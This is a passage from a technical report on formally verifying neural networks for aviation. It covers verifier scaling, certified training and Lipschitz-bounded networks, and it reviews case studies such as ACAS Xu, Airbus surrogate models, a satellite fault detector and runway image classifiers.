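The radius ε matters because a wider box makes more neurons unstable. In the earlier two-neuron example, the neuron b = ReLU(x + 0.5) is active throughout the box around x = 0 when ε is at most 0.5, and unstable when ε is larger. A high success rate may apply only to very small regions. On the competition's MetaRoom benchmark, α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 queries, on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters, but the queries covered camera movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

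A verifier can divide the input box itself only if the network has few inputs. Halving every input range gives four boxes for two inputs and 32 for five, but 2³⁰⁷² for a small colour photograph. This helps explain why TLL networks with tens of millions of parameters are manageable.

Developers can sometimes reformulate a query so that it has fewer inputs. In one benchmark, a network steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. An image generator placed in front of the network reduces each query to four inputs: the aircraft's position across the taxiway, its heading error and two numbers that represent the surroundings. Most tools settled all 60 queries. However, the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

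Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. The program Relusplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its neurons are unstable, which makes the same property harder to prove.

Network size still affects verification in some settings. Ladner and colleagues report a test of α,β-CROWN on networks whose developer had trained them to be easy to verify, using 10,000 images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the full brightness range, widening the network raised the share of images that timed out from 6.6 to 14.3 per cent. For a separate pair of networks, trained and tested at 8/255, the share was 1.3 per cent at both widths.

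### Reusing proofs and choosing cases

A developer often has many similar queries about one input, for example whether a decision survives arbitrary changes to any few pixels. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied how much one proof can help with the next. Suppose a verifier has shown that every combination of layer-two values within a certain box, called a *template*, leads to the right decision. If a later query's layer-two values all lie inside the template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

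The possible saving depends on how many queries the template catches and how early. In a seven-layer network whose layers take equally long, a template after layer two that catches half the queries saves at most 0.5 × 5/7, or 36 per cent of the work. Building and checking templates uses up part of this saving.

Reuse fails when similar queries have different unstable neurons. A template has to contain the range of every neuron in every query it covers, so a neuron that is unstable in any one query is also unstable in the template, and the template may become too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues' tool, FastCert, runs a few queries to determine where to place templates, or whether to use them at all. On average it ran 1.13 times as fast as the earlier reuse method.

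Ren and colleagues instead tried to search the cases faster. Ordinary branch and bound recomputes the bound after every split. Because the bound usually rises as more neurons are split, their method can skip ahead by several neurons and then search backwards for the point where the proof first succeeds. If the proof first succeeds after 12 splits, checking depths 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and then 12, 10 and 11 takes nine bound calculations instead of 13.

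On 500 queries about handwritten digits and small photographs, this reduced average time by 17 to 30 per cent. The bound does not always rise steadily, and for one of the five networks it did so along only 72 per cent of paths. The savings are useful for a developer with thousands of queries, but they don't change how the problem grows. One extra unstable neuron can double the number of cases, which more than cancels a 30 per cent saving.

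### Training a network so that proofs succeed

*Certified training* puts the verifier's bound into the loss function. A robust network should have a low loss at each training example and also at the worst point in the box around it, but finding that point exactly is as hard as verification. *Adversarial training* searches for a bad point and trains on it, which may miss a worse one. Certified training uses the verifier's lower bounds on the margins to calculate a loss that is at least as high as the true worst case:

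max over x′ in the box of loss(x′) ≤ loss calculated from the lower bounds on the margins

With two classes and a margin m, the usual loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). In the two-neuron example, the true margin never falls below 0.1, so the worst-case loss is about 0.64. The interval bound of −0.9 gives a loss of about 1.24. Training to minimize this second loss raises the bound, either by increasing the true margin or by bringing the bound closer to it, which makes the trained network easier to verify.

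Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note with some surprise in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the most successful training methods use interval bounds, the loosest kind. Two recent methods combine these bounds with adversarial training. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the certified and adversarial losses. SABR calculates bounds for a smaller box around a high-loss point that an attack has found. Because this box leaves out part of the region, a low SABR loss doesn't prove robustness, and a verifier still has to check the finished network.

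This final check can take a long time. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their MTL-IBP networks for one setting, with up to 1,000 seconds per query. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced the total to 208 hours and left the ranking of the best networks unchanged. They recommend that researchers aim for networks that can be verified quickly, instead of raising time limits to prove a few more cases.

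### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Another approach limits how strongly a network can react to any change in its input. A network F has Lipschitz constant L if, for all inputs x and x′,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

In Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences), a change of length r can therefore move the vector of scores by at most L·r. The margin changes most when one score falls and the other rises by the same amount, which gives a change of at most √2·L·r. The decision therefore stays the same for every change shorter than the certified radius:

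r = margin/(√2·L)

For a margin of 0.6 between the two highest scores and L = 1, the radius is about 0.42. The network runs only once to produce the margin, and no separate verifier is needed. The component could therefore calculate a radius for each new input during operation, which is impractical with a complete verifier. The formula assumes exact arithmetic, but real computers round, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) examines such certificates under that rounding.

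A Euclidean radius describes a ball, while most verification queries use boxes, so the two are not directly comparable. The largest box inside a ball of radius r lets each of n inputs change by up to r/√n. A radius of 0.42 therefore lets each of five inputs change by 0.19, but each of the 3,072 values in a small colour photograph by only 0.0077, just under 2/255.

A small L is hard to obtain. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid L for the whole network, but usually one much larger than necessary. Seven layers with a constant of 3 each give L = 2,187, which would reduce the radius in the example to about 0.0002. Designers therefore build networks from layers whose constant is at most 1. Many use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length.

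Very large networks can be certified this way. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that most earlier Lipschitz-bounded systems had at most 32 million parameters, and scales the approach to between one and two billion. On the ImageNet photograph collection, this raised the share of images with a correct and certified decision by up to 8 per cent over earlier Lipschitz networks, at a Euclidean radius of 1.

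The constraint also restricts what a layer can do. Image networks normally use convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels with learned weights. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image edges preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. They therefore replaced convolutions with shifts and used other layers to mix information.

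### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, shows the price. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. Ladner and colleagues give these results for a seven-layer network with certified training:

| Largest change per pixel | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
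|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

Kaulen and colleagues find that networks with certified training generally do far worse on unchanged images than conventionally trained ones. They also find that progress at larger radii has stalled, with the oldest methods still among the best. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that Lipschitz-bounded networks perform best at 8/255, so better results than those in the second row are possible.

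Suppose a component has to classify at least 80 per cent of images correctly. The first network meets this requirement. The second fails it, regardless of how many of its decisions are proved robust. Even for the first network, about a third of the test images have no proof that the decision is correct and stays the same under every permitted change. Some of these images are misclassified. Timeouts can account for at most 6.6 percentage points, so at least 10.9 per cent of all test images are classified correctly but have a permitted change that would overturn the decision.

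The developer therefore has to set the accuracy requirement first. They can then take ε from the known sensor error and, among the networks that are accurate enough, choose the one with the highest certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues' method suits this because it produces a range of networks in which neither accuracy nor certified accuracy can improve without lowering the other. In one setting, their better tuning of the training alone raised both measures by more than a percentage point over earlier SABR results.

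However, published figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Researchers commonly tune their training settings on the same test images they use to report results. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, the results were worse in every comparison. EASA's learning assurance process requires test data that played no part in training, so a developer should expect lower figures than those in the literature.

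Some components can avoid the trade-off between accuracy and ease of verification. For networks like ACAS Xu, with few inputs and a few hundred neurons, verifiers can already resolve every competition query in under two minutes. A developer can therefore train such a network for accuracy first and use certified training only if the proofs fail.

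## What have projects proved about networks that read sensor and flight data?

The most complete results are for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Its networks have only five inputs each, and engineers can compare the networks' advisories with the original table. Projects on bearings, aircraft structures and satellites have lacked one or both of these advantages, and their proofs cover less.

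### Ten properties of ACAS Xu

The neural network version of ACAS Xu replaces a table of over 2 gigabytes with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. The designers chose fixed values for two of the seven inputs, the previous advisory and the time until loss of vertical separation, and trained one network for each combination. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score, whereas HCAS selects the one with the highest.

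Earlier evidence for ACAS Xu included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out faults between the simulated points. Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, therefore wrote ten expectations as formal properties and checked each on the networks it applied to:

| Expected behaviour | Networks checked | Proved | Counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
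| Similar encounters: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
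| Consistent advisories in one region (three properties) | 1 each | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 were harmless. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may score "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. The developers decided that this was acceptable, so the property was too strict. The last counterexample was a real disagreement between the network and the table, which had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. A verifier can't distinguish these two cases, so someone who understands the function has to review each counterexample.

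The recorded running times add up to about ten days, and checking one property of one network took 50 hours, far longer than today's best verifiers take. Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five arbitrary points of one network. For one point, they found a counterexample at a radius of 0.05 and proved robustness at 0.025. For another, the proof took six seconds at a radius of 0.01 and four hours at 0.1. They expected different inputs to have different safe radii, and concluded that engineers would have to set the acceptable threshold for each input.

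The solver used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed. It measured its rounding error at intervals and recalculated from the original equations when the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues state that this does not guarantee soundness. Because a rounding error could in principle have made a result wrong, their proofs were, strictly speaking, strong evidence.

### Using the table as the requirement

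Ten properties can't describe everything a collision avoidance system should do. Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, considered them insufficient for certification, partly because nobody had linked them to the ACAS Xu standard. The standard includes the table, so these French researchers took the table itself as the requirement. Their hybrid design uses networks where it can prove that they agree with the table, and keeps the table everywhere else:

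1. The grid values of the table divide the input space into boxes, with a table entry at each corner.
2. For each box, a verifier works out which advisories the network could give anywhere inside it.
3. The box passes if the table gives each of those advisories at one or more of the corners.
4. The developer stores the table entries for every box that fails or remains undecided.
5. In flight, a check module finds the box that contains the current encounter. It uses the stored entries if there are any, and the network otherwise.

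The condition in step 3 is

N(B) ⊆ T(B)

where N(B) is the set of advisories the network can give in box B and T(B) is the set the table gives at its corners. If every corner has "strong left", the network must give "strong left" throughout the box. If some corners have "strong left" and others "weak left", the network may give either. About 87 per cent of the boxes had only one advisory at their corners, so for most of them the condition requires exact agreement.

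The full five-dimensional space has 36.8 billion boxes. Damour and colleagues fixed the two speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second, which they describe as the worst case in most situations, and considered only encounters with no time left before loss of vertical separation. This left 304,000 three-dimensional boxes. DeepPoly, the linear relaxation method, made a first pass over these in about 15 minutes. Two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then took between 48 and 63 hours to check the boxes DeepPoly left undecided. At that rate, the same hardware would take more than 600 years to check all 36.8 billion, although newer tools and parallel computing would shorten that time considerably.

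The slow boxes were mostly those where the system orders an avoidance manoeuvre, because the scores of the competing advisories are close together there. The networks were also less accurate at short range. Christensen and colleagues report that the two best designs had an overall agreement with the table of 95.4 and 95.8 per cent. These averages make the networks look somewhat better than they are, because about 95 per cent of the entries at ranges beyond 10,000 feet are "clear of conflict", compared with 15 per cent below 5,000 feet. The stored extracts of the table for these two designs took up only 162 and 39 kilobytes.

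Christensen and colleagues' own version, from 2026, runs the network on every entry of the HCAS table and stores the entries it gets wrong. Their best networks reproduce at least 97 per cent of the entries, and the network and stored entries together are almost three orders of magnitude smaller than the table. This check needs no verifier, so it is easy to apply to a fine grid. However, it shows agreement only at the grid points, and real encounters nearly always fall between them. Rounding every input to a grid point before it reaches the network would address this, and Cofer lists such rounding as an option for simple systems. Scale is another limitation, because the tables for the full ACAS X specifications are up to four orders of magnitude larger than the ones Christensen and colleagues compressed.

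To support approval, Damour and colleagues built an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence. It has 120 elements and covers the whole development of the system. They anticipated that an authority could still object to the lack of traceability inside the networks, even if the networks agreed with an accepted table, so they added simulations that compare the network design with the table design in all kinds of encounters. A follow-up, *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, turned the argument into reusable patterns for the aviation machine learning standard that the industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE were preparing.

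ACAS Xu, which the MLEAP project also used, is an unusually favourable case. It has only three or five inputs, so a developer can divide the whole input space into boxes and check each one. The lookup table that the network approximates provides complete requirements from the start. It can also act as the backup where the network fails, since its entries are correct by definition. Cofer observes that machine learning isn't strictly necessary for such functions, because an alternative already exists and the network only saves memory or computing time. The developers of most other networks have no such table. Even for ACAS Xu, showing that the network agrees with the table at each moment doesn't prove that a whole sequence of advisories keeps two aircraft apart. Proving that requires an analysis of the network together with the aircraft's motion.

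### Bearing life and ForMuLA

ForMuLA, the 2023 project by EASA and Collins Aerospace, applied formal methods to a Collins network that had no reference table. The network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate, so an error has less immediate consequences than a wrong collision advisory.

*Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) presents the estimator and its properties as a test problem for verifiers. Ladner and colleagues describe three convolutional versions that differ in number of filters and input size. The smallest has 400 inputs, 80 times as many as an ACAS Xu network and far too many to cover the input space box by box.

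Collins therefore replaced general requirements with local ones. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) took two requirements that should hold everywhere, stability and monotonicity, and checked them only near points from the test dataset. Abstract interpretation, the general name for bound calculations like those in interval and linear methods, proves the property where the bounds are tight enough, and simulation searches for violations. If they produce neither a proof nor a violation near a point, the property remains undecided there.

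Replacing the global properties with local ones makes the proofs possible but weakens what they establish. Each proof covers every input near one test point, but together the proofs may cover only a tiny part of the operational design domain. Kirov and colleagues describe the test points as representative, but they left it to future work to show how closely the local properties approximate the global ones. An assessor would need to see that shown before accepting the local proofs as evidence for the general requirement.

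EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* nevertheless concludes that formal methods can assess stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour for several key objectives in EASA's concept paper. According to EASA's announcement, the project also identified some of these methods as efficient *means of compliance*, which are ways for an applicant to show that a product meets an objective. Scalability remained the main obstacle, particularly for networks with many inputs. Tools have since overcome that obstacle for networks of this size, and α,β-CROWN resolved every bearing-life query in the 2026 competition.

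### A learned collision avoidance planner

Boeing trained a different kind of collision avoidance network by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. This method has no precomputed table of right answers, so engineers have to write down each behaviour they expect. Cong Liu, Darren Cofer and Denis Osipychev checked some of these behaviours with the verifier Marabou in 2023.

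They proved that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder when the two fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. But for an oncoming intruder, they found a counterexample in which the aircraft did not turn away even at the minimum distance, which Cofer classes as unintended behaviour. A proof for one type of encounter therefore gives no assurance about a closely related type. Cofer also notes that the study left open how to use such results to improve the training and how much of the input space a list of properties covers.

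The same presentation describes a demonstration in which a neural network and a backup program each plan an avoidance manoeuvre. A separate module predicts both trajectories and selects a plan. Collins also ran this arrangement with a deliberately defective network. With this design, a developer doesn't have to remove every counterexample from the network, but the safety argument depends on the module that selects the plan.

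Liu points out in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* that counterexamples outside the operational design domain have no meaning for certification, so the developer's description of that domain also affects which counterexamples matter. Developers commonly take the smallest and largest value of each input in the training data and allow every combination, even though sensor readings are often strongly correlated. If the data run from 15 °C at sea level to −56 °C at 11 kilometres, the resulting domain also includes 15 °C at 11 kilometres.

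Liu proposes using the *convex hull* of the data instead, which is the set of all weighted averages of the data points p₁ to pₙ:

x = λ₁p₁ + … + λₙpₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λₙ = 1

In the temperature example, the data lie close to a line, so the hull is a narrow band that excludes the impossible corner. Current verifiers can use the hull directly because it is defined by linear conditions. It works less well if the true relationship is curved, because the hull also contains averages of real readings, and some of those may be impossible. The hull can also exclude rare but real conditions that are missing from the data, and a proof over the hull does not cover them.

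### Stress in aircraft structures

Airbus has studied *surrogate* networks, which replace slow engineering simulations. One estimates the stress in parts of an aircraft from the loads on it. Maintenance programmes currently assume that all aircraft in a fleet have had similar, conservatively estimated histories. Faster calculations could let an airline plan maintenance for each aircraft from its own flights. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of research prototypes with 216 inputs, two hidden layers of 165 neurons and 81 outputs, or about 77,000 parameters.

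Aircraft structure experts helped to define the stability requirement. Each load may vary by up to 5 per cent of its value. An output fᵢ(x) above 10 in absolute value may then change by at most 5 per cent, while a smaller one may change by at most 1:

|fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 0.05·|fᵢ(x)| if |fᵢ(x)| > 10, and ≤ 1 otherwise

The network is unstable at a test point if any of its 81 outputs violates this condition. Ducoffe and colleagues checked 1,000 points in three stages. They first ran a gradient-based adversarial attack to look for a violation. Where the attack found none, they used CROWN to try to prove stability, and then mixed-integer programming to decide the remaining points. The table compares a network trained for two passes through the data with one trained for 500.

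| | 2 passes | 500 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable (attack found a violation) | 442 | 448 |
| Proved stable by CROWN | 554 | 529 |
| Proved stable by mixed-integer programming | 4 | 23 |
| Time for all three stages | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time with mixed-integer programming alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

Verification produced a definite result for every test point in minutes on a single computer. The networks failed the requirement at about 45 per cent of the points. Longer training didn't help, and it left more points for the slow exact method. Ducoffe and colleagues conclude that developers should make stability part of the training objective. They acknowledge that their results cover a finite number of points and don't prove stability across the whole input domain.

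The networks could fail the requirement even if they reproduce the physics well. Suppose a stress is the difference between two loads of 100 and 80, which is 20. If the first load rises by 5 per cent and the second falls by 5 per cent, the loads become 105 and 76 and the stress becomes 29, an increase of 45 per cent. A perfectly accurate surrogate would violate the requirement here, because the two loads can vary independently. The step in the tolerance also has an effect, because an output just below 10 is allowed to change by 1, but one just above 10 by only about 0.5. Ducoffe and colleagues found most counterexamples above 10, and they suggest investigating whether looser limits would be feasible.

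In a later presentation, Ducoffe reported that most outputs were naturally robust but about 40 per cent were problematic. Airbus tried to improve them by adding a perturbed version of each training input and training the network to give either the original answer or one inside the permitted range. This made the networks more stable, though some became "stable but not accurate". For example, a network that gave the same stress for every load would be perfectly stable but would be no use for predicting stress.

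Airbus also tried certified training, with a separate single-output network for each of five problematic outputs out of the original network's 81. Attacks succeeded 5 to 10 per cent less often than against the earlier models. The gain is modest and covers only a small part of the original network, though Ducoffe called it promising.

Another Airbus surrogate network estimates an aircraft's braking distance. Vidot (2022), in *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, used mixed-integer programming to check the network's monotonicity across the input space instead of at test points. The method divides the space and calculates lower and upper limits on the share of its volume where monotonicity fails. For example, limits of 1 and 3 per cent would mean that the network violates monotonicity in at least 1 per cent of the space and respects it in at least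 97 per cent. An assessor learns more from these limits than from a single counterexample, although a share of the volume is not the probability of a violation. Urban, in *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, applies abstract interpretation to the same task.

### Fault detection on a satellite

In the cases so far, the verifier could analyse the whole function from sensor values to output, but in a satellite project by the French company Thales and KTH, a university in Stockholm, it could not. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) studies a program that looks for signs of failure in reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn a satellite. The program reads the wheel's spin rate and friction over time and distinguishes four types of anomaly, A to D,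 each with three levels of urgency.

Conventional code first estimates how the friction changes. Simple thresholds detect anomalies A and B. For C and D, the program summarises the changes in friction as a histogram, which a separate neural network for each anomaly then classifies. Each network has one hidden layer of ten neurons and is tiny even compared with the ACAS Xu networks. The whole program detected 99.6 per cent of the anomalies in the validation data.

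A full robustness proof would have to start from noise in the measurements. The verifier would calculate every histogram the noise could produce and show that the network gives them all the same class. Longuet and colleagues couldn't calculate these histograms because the conventional code around the networks consists of complex Python calculations that no available tool could analyse.

The researchers estimated by experiment which histograms the noise could produce. They added noise to a measurement series ten times, computed the ten histograms, and took the lowest and highest value of each bar as the bounds of an envelope. Marabou then checked every histogram inside the envelope, with one query for each wrong class. Its result is a proof about the network's behaviour within the envelope, but the envelope may leave out histograms that the noise could produce and include others that it could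 not.

Longuet and colleagues found that the envelope changed little after ten repetitions, but ten is still a small number. If a quantity varies continuously and independently from one repetition to the next, the eleventh value has a 2/11 (18 per cent) probability of falling outside the range of the first ten. The proof doesn't cover such a value, even if it is only slightly outside the range. Counterexamples also need care, because a histogram inside the envelope may be one that no real measurement produces. In one case, Marabou found that the network's output changed from the lowest urgency level to the middle one for a histogram inside the envelope produced by noise of 0.5 per cent of the signal's amplitude.

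Scale errors of more than 2 per cent strongly affected the networks' classifications. Missing data had much less effect for most classes, even when half the measurements were gone. The networks did better when Longuet and colleagues tested only whether the networks still detected the anomaly, regardless of its urgency. In that test, scale errors were more likely to hide a real anomaly than to cause a false alarm, and a hidden anomaly is the more dangerous of the two for a satellite that nobody can repair.

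The project also looked for regions, defined without reference to any single measurement, where the class is certain. For the most urgent form of anomaly C, for example, Marabou proved that the network always gives the right class if the histogram lies within certain limits and its weighted sum (the total of each bar's height times its position) is between 2.56 and 4.29. All the correctly classified histograms of that class met the condition on the weighted sum. A similar rule for the least urgent form left out 11 per cent of that form's correctly classified histograms. A program could easily check these rules during operation and flag the classifications that no proof covers. Longuet and colleagues found no such rule for the middle level of C or for any class of D. They conclude that formal methods are mature enough for industrial use, even for algorithms not designed with verification in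 mind.

### Which networks suit this kind of evidence

All these networks are modest in size, and in every project engineers could write the expected behaviour as numerical conditions. The number of inputs most affected how much of the input space the proofs covered. Researchers proved properties over whole regions of flight conditions for networks with three to five inputs, but only in the neighbourhood of individual test points for networks with 216 or 400.

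Another kind of proof establishes a limit on a network's generalisation error, which developers usually estimate statistically. The method divides the input space into parts. Arthur Clavière of Collins Aerospace restricts it to functions with only a few well-defined, bounded inputs.

Cofer uses similar criteria to suggest two groups of networks that authorities could approve first. The first is low-criticality components, such as Level D software. The second is simple networks with a few numerical inputs, each with a known minimum and maximum. Cofer considers approval of this second group possible even at Level A, where EASA does not yet accept trained components. The developer would have to follow the full learning assurance process and show that the network has no unintended behaviour, using formal methods, conventional mathematics or extremely dense training and test data. Cofer excludes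 vision networks from this group because they are much larger and their requirements are harder to write.

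## What have projects proved about networks that read camera images?

The published proofs support Cofer's caution about vision networks. Projects have proved that several camera networks give the same answers when brightness or contrast changes slightly. Proofs of robustness to pixel noise and camera movement cover far fewer images or much smaller changes.

### What changes with images

The number of inputs makes proofs difficult, since a 32 × 32 greyscale image has 1,024 and a 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608. Written requirements also can't define which pixel values make up a runway, so projects prove local robustness around individual photographs that a person has labelled.

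The usual box around an image also represents the wrong changes. It lets each pixel vary independently, so most of the images in it are the original with random speckle. Fog, glare and a new viewing angle change many pixels together, some of them by a lot. If the camera turns slightly, a pixel at the edge of a white runway marking can go from almost black to almost white. With pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a box that contains the new image must have an ε close to 1. Such a box contains nearly every possible picture, and no useful network could give the same answer for all of them.

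A small box can also leave out a change that a person would hardly notice. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show an example in which a network classified a red traffic light in a dashboard photograph as green after one pixel was changed to green.

### Brightness and contrast as one parameter

Some realistic changes have simple formulas. If x is the original image and x′ the changed one, then for every pixel i

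brightness: x′ᵢ = xᵢ + b, with −β ≤ b ≤ β

contrast: x′ᵢ = μ + c(xᵢ − μ), with 1 − γ ≤ c ≤ 1 + γ

A brightness change adds the same shift b to every pixel. A contrast change multiplies each pixel's distance from a fixed grey value μ by a factor c. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) built these formulas into the network as an extra first layer. For brightness, the original pixel values stay fixed, and the layer adds a new input, b, to each of them. An ordinary verifier can then check the property with one free input instead of 1,024.

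The bounds also become tighter. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,024 pixels, half with weight 0.01 and half with weight −0.01. Noise of up to 0.05 per pixel can push every term in the same direction and change the sum by 0.05 × 10.24, or about 0.51. A brightness shift of 0.05 changes the positive and negative terms equally, so the sum stays the same. In general, the largest changes are

noise: ε·Σ|wᵢ|, brightness: β·|Σwᵢ|

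Fewer neurons are then unstable, and the verifier can split the range of b if the bounds are still too loose.

Contrast is less convenient than brightness because the contrast factor c multiplies the pixel values, so those values have to be fixed numbers. Elboher and colleagues therefore built a separate network for each image and could not combine contrast with noise. They could combine brightness with noise, but then all the pixels vary again.

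Both formulas are idealised. Adding b preserves every difference between pixels, but a camera can't record anything brighter than white, so glare reduces the differences between bright pixels. Uniform haze fits the contrast formula if μ is the haze's brightness and c is below 1. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so c would have to vary across the image.

### An Airbus classifier for taxiing

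Airbus is developing classifiers to help pilots watch for vehicles and people while taxiing, using video from 400 flights that it recorded for an earlier project on autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing. Elboher and colleagues verified a prototype that Airbus will not use in products. The prototype takes a 224 × 224 greyscale crop centred on one object, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, and classifies it as aircraft, vehicle, person or no object. It has about 8,000 ReLU neurons and classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly.

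For each correctly classified image, the researchers wanted a proof or a counterexample for every combination of five noise levels and six brightness levels, and for each of nine contrast levels. A proof for a large change also covers smaller ones, and a counterexample to a small change also applies to larger ones. On a grid of noise against brightness, the border between proved and refuted cells therefore forms a staircase, and their algorithm follows it instead of checking every cell. The verifier, Marabou, ran 13,231 queries for noise and brightness and 3,915 for contrast. About 60 per cent of the answers followed from other results without a query.

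Each query had a time limit of six and a quarter hours, and each image had a limit of 80 hours. The noise and brightness results leave out 48 images whose analysis timed out. The table shows selected results, in numbers of images.

| Permitted change | Proved | Counterexample | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness, up to 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast, up to 10% | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
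| Contrast, up to 50% | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast, up to 90% | 241 | 901 | 3 |
| Noise, up to 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise, up to 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| Noise up to 0.05 with brightness up to 0.1 | 194 | 371 | 532 |
| Noise up to 0.05 with brightness up to 0.4 | 69 | 533 | 495 |

Noise gave by far the worst results. At a noise level of 0.05, which is about 13 of the 255 steps between black and white, Marabou proved 21 per cent of the images robust, refuted 30 per cent and could not decide the other 49 per cent. With a brightness shift ten times as large, it proved 87 per cent robust. Proofs also took longer for noise, averaging over half an hour at a level of 0.1, compared with 70 to 84 seconds for brightness alone.

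Part of this difference follows from the definitions. Every brightness shift of up to 0.1 is also a noise pattern of up to 0.1, so a network can never be more robust to noise than to brightness at the same limit. The gap is still large, with 24 counterexamples for brightness and 829 for noise at a limit of 0.1. Elboher and colleagues find the result somewhat reassuring, because engineers can reduce some sensor noise but can't control the light at an airport.

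An assessor would also count the 197 images that the classifier got wrong before any brightness shift or noise was applied. Certified accuracy over all 1,342 test images is therefore at least about 80 per cent for brightness shifts of 0.1 and 17.5 per cent for noise of 0.05.

### Two Boeing systems

In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (2021), Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues checked two systems that Boeing had developed for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. They used Venus, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming.

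The first system classifies obstacles in 255 × 255 colour images. Boeing trained it on vehicles and people only, and it reports a novel object if neither class scores above its threshold. Boeing used aeroplanes to test this last response. The thresholds gave a false alarm rate of 20 per cent and an overall error rate of 30 per cent. The network has about 100,000 neurons, and Venus at first ran out of memory or time. Kouvaros and colleagues then rewrote its encoding to use the fact that each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small part of the layer before. They tested 20 correctly classified images, with two hours per query:

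| Noise radius ε | Proved | Counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The successful proofs cover extremely small changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, an 8-bit camera records them in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. A box with a radius of 0.001 would then contain no 8-bit image except the original. At a radius of 0.01, which allows each pixel to change by up to two steps, Venus proved nothing and found counterexamples for half the images. In one counterexample, the network reported a known vehicle as a novel object.

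The second system takes eight numbers as input instead of images: the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and of another vehicle. It estimates the probability of a collision on landing and rejects the landing if the probability is too high. Venus settled every query in less than a second, whereas each proof for the image classifier took about 40 minutes at the smallest radius. The system still classified all 50 safe situations as safe at the largest radius tested, but two of the 50 collision situations had counterexamples even at the smallest radius, so a small error in the inputs could suppress a warning. The system was most sensitive to the other vehicle's speed.

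### Runway detectors and box overlap

A landing system has to find the runway in the image as well as recognise it. An object detector outputs the coordinates of a *bounding box*, a rectangle around the object, so there is no second class against which to measure a margin. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, replaced the margin with *intersection over union* (IoU), the standard measure of how well two boxes match:

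IoU = area of overlap / total area covered by the two boxes

An IoU of 1 means the boxes are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap. The detector is stable at an image if the IoU between its box and the true box is at least 0.5 for every permitted change.

A verifier first computes a lower and an upper limit for each of the box's four coordinates. The proof then finds the lowest IoU of any box within these limits. The IoU only falls as a coordinate moves away from its true value, so the worst box has every coordinate at one of its limits, which leaves at most 16 boxes to check.

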